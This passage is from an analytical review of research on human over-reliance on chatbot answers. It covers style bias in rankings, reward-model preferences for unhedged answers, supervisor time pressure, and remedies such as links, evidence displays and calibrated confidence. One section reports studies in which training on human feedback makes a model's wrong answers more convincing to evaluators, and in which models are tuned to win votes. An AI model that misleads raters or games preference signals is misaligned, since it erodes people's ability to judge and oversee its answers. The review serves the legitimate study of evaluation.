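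Adjusting the ranking for style did not improve its agreement with tests that do not depend on votes. Its rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. An improvement would be expected if style were only a bias. However, the declines could be chance, and the comparison covered only 38 models, so the result does not show that style is a sign of quality.

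Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by 3.1% when they had asked more. Perhaps they relied less on appearance once they had seen more of each model. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully.

To settle this, researchers would have to show randomly chosen visitors the same words with and without formatting. The replay experiment on the same site randomly varied how an answer appeared over time, but not its formatting.

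### Newer models and reward models

Rankings can influence training when a company builds a model to win votes. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, even to experienced evaluators offered a bonus for accuracy. The evidence from Hosking and colleagues is less direct. They found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They suggest that its training on human feedback was the reason, but the models also differed in other ways.

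More recently, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models directly, on pairs of answers almost exactly like the one in the grapefruit example. The paper used questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and worded the answers either plainly or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front.

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Adding a hedge to the right answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to drop its hedges, including those on wrong answers.

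Developers can correct a reward model's length bias, but they can also overcorrect it. An older reward model favored long answers. Developers trained several newer models on data chosen to remove that preference, and these models now penalize long answers, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal activity for hedged and plain answers, and removed that component before the model produced its score. The reward models then tended to score the plain wording higher on questions where they had picked the right answer, and the hedged wording higher where they had picked a wrong one. The models therefore contained some information about their own errors, which the preference for plain wording had been hiding.

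The five reward models are small public ones, and those behind the leading chatbots may behave differently. In *Wrong with Confidence*, chatbots left most of their wrong answers unhedged, which is consistent with a similar bias. Only 2% of the wrong answers were assertive, though, so most of the unhedged ones were plain statements. The figures also don't show whether ratings were the cause, since a model may leave a wrong answer unhedged because it didn't detect the error.

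*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges have style biases of their own, so replacing human raters with them does not avoid the problem.

### Seconds to accept or reject

Raters can usually take their time, but someone who supervises an AI system while it works may have only seconds to decide. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 17 volunteers in virtual reality. The volunteers watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone, and each time an object came into view, they had 2.5 seconds to say whether it was a target. An AI assistant colored a marker red for a target and blue for anything else, and the volunteers knew it could be wrong.

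One assistant gave its opinion immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The table shows the percentage of the volunteers' decisions that were correct.

| Assistant | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate | 87.1 | 50.2 |
| Slow, more accurate | 90.3 | 61.1 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice caused "blind compliance." But on questions with two possible answers, people given wrong advice were still right 50.2% of the time, so they followed it in at most half of these cases.

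Speed and accuracy varied together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference. The delay is a plausible cause, because higher accuracy might be expected to have the opposite effect. People who notice that an assistant is usually right should follow it more, including when it is wrong. The delay may have given people time to look at the object for themselves, or some may have answered before the slow advice appeared, so it could not have misled them. Testing two more assistants, one fast and 90% accurate and one slow and 78% accurate, would separate the effects of speed and accuracy.

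The order of the tasks may matter too. The paper first states that visibility stayed the same throughout and only the assistant changed, but elsewhere states that the blocks alternated between low and high workload in a fixed order. If the assistants also alternated in a fixed order, everyone had slightly more practice with one of them.

Human supervision slightly improved accuracy with the fast assistant and reduced it with the slow one. Given how often each assistant was right, the volunteers' decisions were correct about 79% of the time with the fast assistant, which would have scored 78% alone, and 87% with the slow one, which would have scored 90% alone. The volunteers corrected many of the AI's errors but also overruled it when it was right, and with the slow assistant they introduced more errors than they fixed.

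Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining people's recorded answers, weighted by response time. When the advice was wrong, teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. The researchers attribute this to slow advice making people's errors less similar, so that the errors cancel out in a group. That cannot be the whole reason, because eight people who are each right 61% of the time and make completely independent errors would be right only about 73% of the time by simple majority vote, counting ties as half. The weighting by response time probably accounts for much of the slow-assistant teams' accuracy.

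### Experience, pay and training

Hosking and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone might sway trained raters with a financial incentive less easily, but they did not test this. Their crowdworkers earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so low pay is not an obvious explanation for the errors they missed. But the pay was a flat 60 pence per pair of answers, which at that hourly rate implies less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error. Workers who looked up every fact would have earned less per hour than those who skimmed.

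Experience and accuracy bonuses do not make people immune, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators had both. They may still help, but testing this would require comparing such evaluators with people who had neither.

Education does not clearly protect people from these effects either. Scale AI's users favored longer and more heavily formatted answers, though 89% of them had a college degree. In three of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' four experiments, people's choices did not depend on their education. In the fourth, people chose between a confident falsehood and an admission of ignorance, then had to judge a sentence. Those with graduate degrees picked the honest response 84% of the time, compared with 24% for those with a bachelor's degree and 90% for those with only a high school education. Each person made five choices, so the graduate figure comes from about nine people and the high school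 figure from about two.

No study seems to have directly tested whether raters' expertise, pay or training changes how they react to response delays. The education of the visitors who voted on compar:IA is unknown. Scale AI records both its users' education and each answer's loading time, so it could at least check whether the link between an answer's loading time and its chance of being preferred is weaker among users with advanced degrees.

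## Pauses and signals that help people judge answers

Raters paid by the piece, supervisors with seconds to decide, and people using a chatbot alone all sometimes accept answers they have not checked. Designers can make people think before accepting an answer, for example by hiding it until they have made a guess. They can also show a signal that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, such as a link to a page that confirms the claim.

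As with Park's slow algorithm, time to think mainly helps people who can partly judge the answer themselves. Others, such as the man with the heart drug, need outside information.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly divides remedies into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. It puts explanations in the second group. But explanations don't help readers judge reliability if they sound equally good for right and wrong answers.

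### What makes a signal informative

A signal helps only if it is harder to produce when the answer is wrong. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, take this idea from costly signaling theory. (A different Zhang tested the messages that explain a chatbot's wait.) Suppose a speaker gains *b* from being believed, and a signal costs *c*(true) to produce when the claim is true and *c*(false) when it is false. The signal separates true claims from false ones when

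*c*(true) < *b* < *c*(false)

because only a speaker with a true claim then finds it worth producing. Good writing used to work a little like this, since it took education and effort. Language models write well at almost no cost whether or not the claim is true, so both costs are now below *b*.

How much a signal helps a reader judge an answer depends on how often it appears with right answers and how often with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and it links to an official leaflet that confirms its claim in 60% of its right answers but only 6% of its wrong ones. A confirming link multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 10, which raises the chance from 80% to about 98%. Without one, the chance falls to 63%. Suppose the words "official guidance says" appear in 60% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. They raise the chance only to 81%, because the chatbot can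 write them just as easily when no such guidance exists.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think about an AI's advice. One made people wait for the advice, one made them decide for themselves before seeing it, and one showed it only if they asked. The idea of such "cognitive forcing functions" comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

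According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues' cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations of the advice, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that the devices most helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who already tended to reason things through. People less inclined to do so, who may need the devices most, benefited less. The article quotes Riva, who thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such devices but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

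A pause can make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, so a fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that they decide better. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Without a pause, people accept 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. With a pause, they accept an average of 76.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. They accept one fewer wrong answer but reject 4.5 more right ones, so the pause is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

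Later evidence on forcing functions is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison* tested them on AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Asking people to examine a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer can help them spot flawed claims. But *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that forcing functions may worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without evaluating it independently. It cites a study that used forcing functions to counter language models' hallucinations, in which people had to read first, highlight passages or formulate their own view. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. When a prompt appears with every answer, people can start clicking through it without thinking.

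### Does the wait itself help?

A forced wait gives people time but does not ensure that they use it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate having time from using it, with 398 people who wrote an essay on the four-day workweek. One group had a standard chatbot from the start. A second group began with a tutoring assistant and got the standard chatbot only after their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A third group also began with the tutor, but each person got the standard chatbot after the same amount of time as someone in the second group, whatever they had written by then. A fourth group had no AI.

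Text copied word for word from the AI made up 47% of the average final essay with the standard chatbot, 27% when people had to earn access to it and 25% when they only had to wait. People whose access was delayed copied much less, whether or not they had to earn it. The tutor may explain this better than the delay, because these people sent it over three-quarters of their messages even though many later got the standard chatbot.

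Everyone then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources, four sound and four flawed. People who had earned access finished faster than those who had only waited, and were about as accurate at finding flawed passages. They were also better at naming the type of flaw in the passages they caught. Across all four groups, people identified only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages (49%), so thinking first did not make them reliable at finding flaws.

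The comparison with waiting is also weaker than it looks because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later, rather than randomly assigning people to wait or to earn access. Partly because of a software fault, 34 of the 94 people in the waiting group never got the standard chatbot before submitting their essays, compared with 9 of the 107 in the group that had to earn it.

Making a chatbot harder to use has drawbacks even when it makes people think. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six chatbots with built-in obstacles. One made people draft their own answer before seeing the model's, and another blurred the response unless they held down four keys at once. All six increased people's workload and the time they took, though people felt the resulting text was more their own. The study did not test whether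 the obstacles helped people reject wrong answers.

Chen and Gero also considered hiding each response until after a long wait. They dropped the idea because a lockout seemed too much for a short chat message and might feel like a punishment. They consider an obstacle productive only if it directs effort toward the task, the person's own reasoning or the AI's text, whereas holding down four keys mostly directs effort toward the keyboard.

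### Delays that only look like thought

A pause can give readers time to think. But NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* notes that people may take a chatbot's pause as a sign that it is thinking, and that a company could exploit this by holding back finished answers for a few seconds.

The ethical objection to such a delay is that it misleads people, since it raises their opinion of an answer only if they believe that the time went into producing it. If a company explained that it had added eight seconds to make its chatbot seem careful, the effect would probably disappear. A pause that gives the reader time to think doesn't have this problem, because a chatbot can ask "Before you see the answer, what do you expect it to be?" and explain why it asks, and the question still works.

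An artificial delay is also uninformative, because a developer can add one to any answer. It makes real delays less informative too, even for people who chose a slower reasoning mode.

Some added delays are not deceptive. Slowing text to reading speed, for example, might help people follow it, and that benefit does not depend on a false belief. Artificial delays may also do little practical harm, since Tan and colleagues found that longer waits made answers seem more thoughtful but did not significantly change trust. But misleading people is objectionable even if the effect is small, and users lose time whether or not the delay persuades them.

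### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* tested two common additions to an answer, an explanation and links to sources. Each of its 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which answered four correctly. Participants could open Theta's links but could not search the internet themselves. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's and the average time they took.

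| Shown with Theta's answer | Matched right answers (%) | Matched wrong answers (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 58 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 64 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 79 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 82 |

When people were given only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

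Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 5, but the difference between those increases could be due to chance. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and these effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.002). The paper does not report the 6-point rise as significant, so the evidence that links reduce under-reliance is weaker than the evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

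Right and wrong answers both came with three links, so the presence of links didn't help people tell them apart. Reading the linked pages could help, because they were real and generally accurate, and an accurate page is unlikely to support a wrong answer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People still accepted most wrong answers when they opened a link, but they resisted 37% of them, compared with 24% when they left the links unopened and 20% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway.

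Nearly half of the participants who were offered Liao and Sundar's optional checking button used it, so people may check more when an interface offers a single clear step. Explanations may have reduced checking in the Theta experiment, where people opened links slightly less often when an explanation was present, though the difference was not quite significant.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. But only three explanations contained contradictions, and people may have rejected more of those answers because the questions were easier. No right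 answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment didn't test how often contradictions lead people to reject right answers.

The best choice again depends on how often the AI is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people decided correctly most often with links alone, at 53% of the time. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would decide correctly 74% of the time with explanations and links, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone.

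### A display of how much evidence supports an answer

Since many people do not open links, an interface could check the evidence for them and show the result. Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed one called Provenance Density, which displays how many of a text's claims have support, such as "5/5", beside the text. They tested it with 81 people, who each rated three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false texts were as well written as the true ones and contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

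| Display | False texts | True texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 |

With the evidence display, people rated true texts more than four points higher than false ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the reported effect size corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90. With the text alone, people rated the false texts slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

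Differences between topics could also explain the result for plain text, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues take as evidence that fluent writing hid the falsehoods. The false plain texts were about silk and matcha, and the true one was about quantum computing. With the "Made with AI" label, the topics were swapped. The four averages in the first two rows could also arise if people rated quantum computing about 1.1 points lower, true texts 0.6 points higher and labelled texts 0.2 points lower. In that case, people might have had some ability to detect the falsehoods even in plain text. Topic is a much less likely explanation for the evidence display's effect, which is far larger.

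The researchers set the indicator by hand, so it always showed strong evidence for true texts and none for false ones. They rightly call the result an upper bound. The indicator moved average ratings by more than two points in the correct direction, which suggests that an incorrect one could also do considerable harm, but that remains untested.

A real version would often be wrong. The researchers' automatic score works roughly like this:

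score = consistency × tanh(total evidence / 5)

To measure consistency, the software has the model answer the same question five times and calculates the share of the ten possible pairs that do not contradict each other. If four answers agree and the fifth contradicts them all, consistency is 0.6. To score the evidence, the software searches the web for each claim and gives more weight to reputable sites and to results that contain the claim's keywords. It then uses the tanh function to compress the total to between 0 and 1.

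In a test on 200 answers, the score was barely better than guessing at telling true answers from false ones, with an area under the curve of 0.535. Consistency alone did better, at 0.60, and the evidence part alone did worse, at 0.47.

The formula helps explain the failure. It checks whether a web page contains a claim's keywords, not whether the page supports the claim. A page warning against grapefruit juice with a certain drug could therefore count as evidence that the combination is safe. The formula also adds up evidence instead of calculating the share of claims that have support. With perfect consistency, one claim with one fully matching top source scores 0.20, and ten such claims score 0.96. Adding five unsupported claims to those ten would leave the score at 0.96. A long, wrong answer that mentions the right names can therefore earn a high score, which makes the signal too easy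 to produce.

### Less trust but the same reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed display with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The display splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims lack support and what the answer leaves out. Participants edited AI-written texts about papers they did not know well, once with this display and once with ordinary citations.

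Participants trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with citations (4.22). But they changed about as much of the text either way. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, on a scale where 1 means leaving the text untouched.

Time pressure may explain why lower trust did not lead to more editing. Correcting a sentence takes longer than doubting it, because it requires finding out what the papers say. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and some complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

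The measure of reliance also fails to distinguish between keeping a correct sentence and keeping a wrong one. With PaperTrail, people could have fixed more errors and left more good sentences alone without changing the average. The study therefore shows that people can trust an answer less without changing how much they edit it, but it does not show whether PaperTrail helped them edit the right things.

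### Showing where the model is unsure

Besides evidence from outside the model, an interface can show the model's own uncertainty, for example by highlighting words the model gave a low probability. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which such highlighting helped people catch errors. They also summarize *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their choices about when to rely on the AI. Removing the direct answer, so that people had to draw the conclusion themselves, had similar results.

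Highlighting low-probability words can mislead readers because a model may split probability among several ways of stating the same fact. Suppose it gives "avoid" a probability of 0.4, "skip" 0.35 and "refuse" 0.25 before the words "grapefruit juice." The interface might highlight whichever one appears, although all three give the same advice. A model can also assign high probabilities to every word of a common misconception.

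Comparing the meaning of repeated answers avoids the problem with synonyms. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had a language model answer each science question several times, then used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, confidence is 70%. These figures were better calibrated than those obtained by asking the model directly how confident it was.

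Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can help people spot guesses, because independent guesses tend to differ, but it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which may be one reason why consistency reached only 0.60 in their test. Their full procedure, including web searches, took 17 to 26 seconds per answer on average, which they consider too long for ordinary chat.

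Developers can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately. One method uses the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by stating the real chance. The average penalty is also lower when the model can better discriminate between its right and wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" has an average penalty of 0.16. If it instead says "95%" for three-quarters of its answers and "35%" for the rest, and is right at those rates, the average falls to about 0.09.

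Developers also have to reward correct answers, because a model could reduce the penalty for inaccurate confidence to zero by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Training for more accurate confidence, as in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, helps readers only if the chatbot shows that confidence, and later training on human ratings could remove the hedges that convey it.

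### When people question answers in real conversations

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying their judgments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined 489,283 answers from real chatbot conversations, each with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 29% of these replies questioned the answer by asking for support ("What is your source?") or disputing it, and the rest continued without visible doubt.

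Some of those users may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the records cannot show. The records also do not show whether the answers were right, so a high rate of questioning could mean healthy caution or needless doubt. And users who ask "Are you sure?" are asking the same model that gave the answer, which can write a reassuring reply whether or not the answer was right.

About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or another outside source, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The gap was probably smaller on users' screens, because the records omit some of what users saw. For example, only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine that normally lists its sources, contained a web address. The software that detected references to outside sources also made mistakes, and correcting for the errors found in a small accuracy check lowers the ratio of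 these references to web addresses from 24 to about 16.

Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to how users replied. Compared with carrying on, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support after an uncertain answer and 4% more likely to dispute it, in relative terms. Hedges can change reliance much more in experiments. But in real conversations, models may hedge mostly on subjects where people would have doubts anyway, or where people expect some doubt and let it pass. Users can also act on a hedge without writing back.

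Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help but only 5% of those that began with writing. People who ask for technical help often find out quickly when a suggestion fails, so they may question answers because they have seen an error, without needing a cue in the wording.

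### The remedies compared

For studies that measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, the table gives changes in percentage points. Changes are relative to showing the answer alone unless stated otherwise, and a minus sign means fewer errors. The figures for hedges come from Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, and those for two-sided explanations come from Palod and colleagues. The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks and participants differed, and several of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

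| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, deciding first or asking for advice | Lower in Buçinca and colleagues' study; possibly higher in some later work | Unclear | Extra time or effort for each decision |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Lower | Unclear | Time to answer them |
| Delay that only looks thoughtful | No clear change | No clear change | The whole delay |
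| Explanation | +5 | −11 | About 6 seconds |
| Links to accurate sources | −10 | −6 | About 21 seconds |
| Explanation and links | −1 | −13 | About 24 seconds |
| Contradictory instead of consistent explanation | −14 | Not tested | Unclear |
| Two-sided explanation | −7 | −7 | More to read |
| First-person hedges on random answers | −15 | −2 | More searching by users |
| Evidence display that is always correct | Ratings of false texts 2.4 points lower out of 10 | Ratings of true texts 2.3 points higher | 17 to 26 seconds to calculate a real score |
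| Claim-by-claim evidence (PaperTrail) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Unclear; harder to use |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Lower | No reliable improvement in when people rely | Often slower |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Not tested alone | Not tested alone | Several answers to generate |
| Training for accurate confidence | Depends on how the chatbot shows it | Depends on how the chatbot shows it | Little for the reader |
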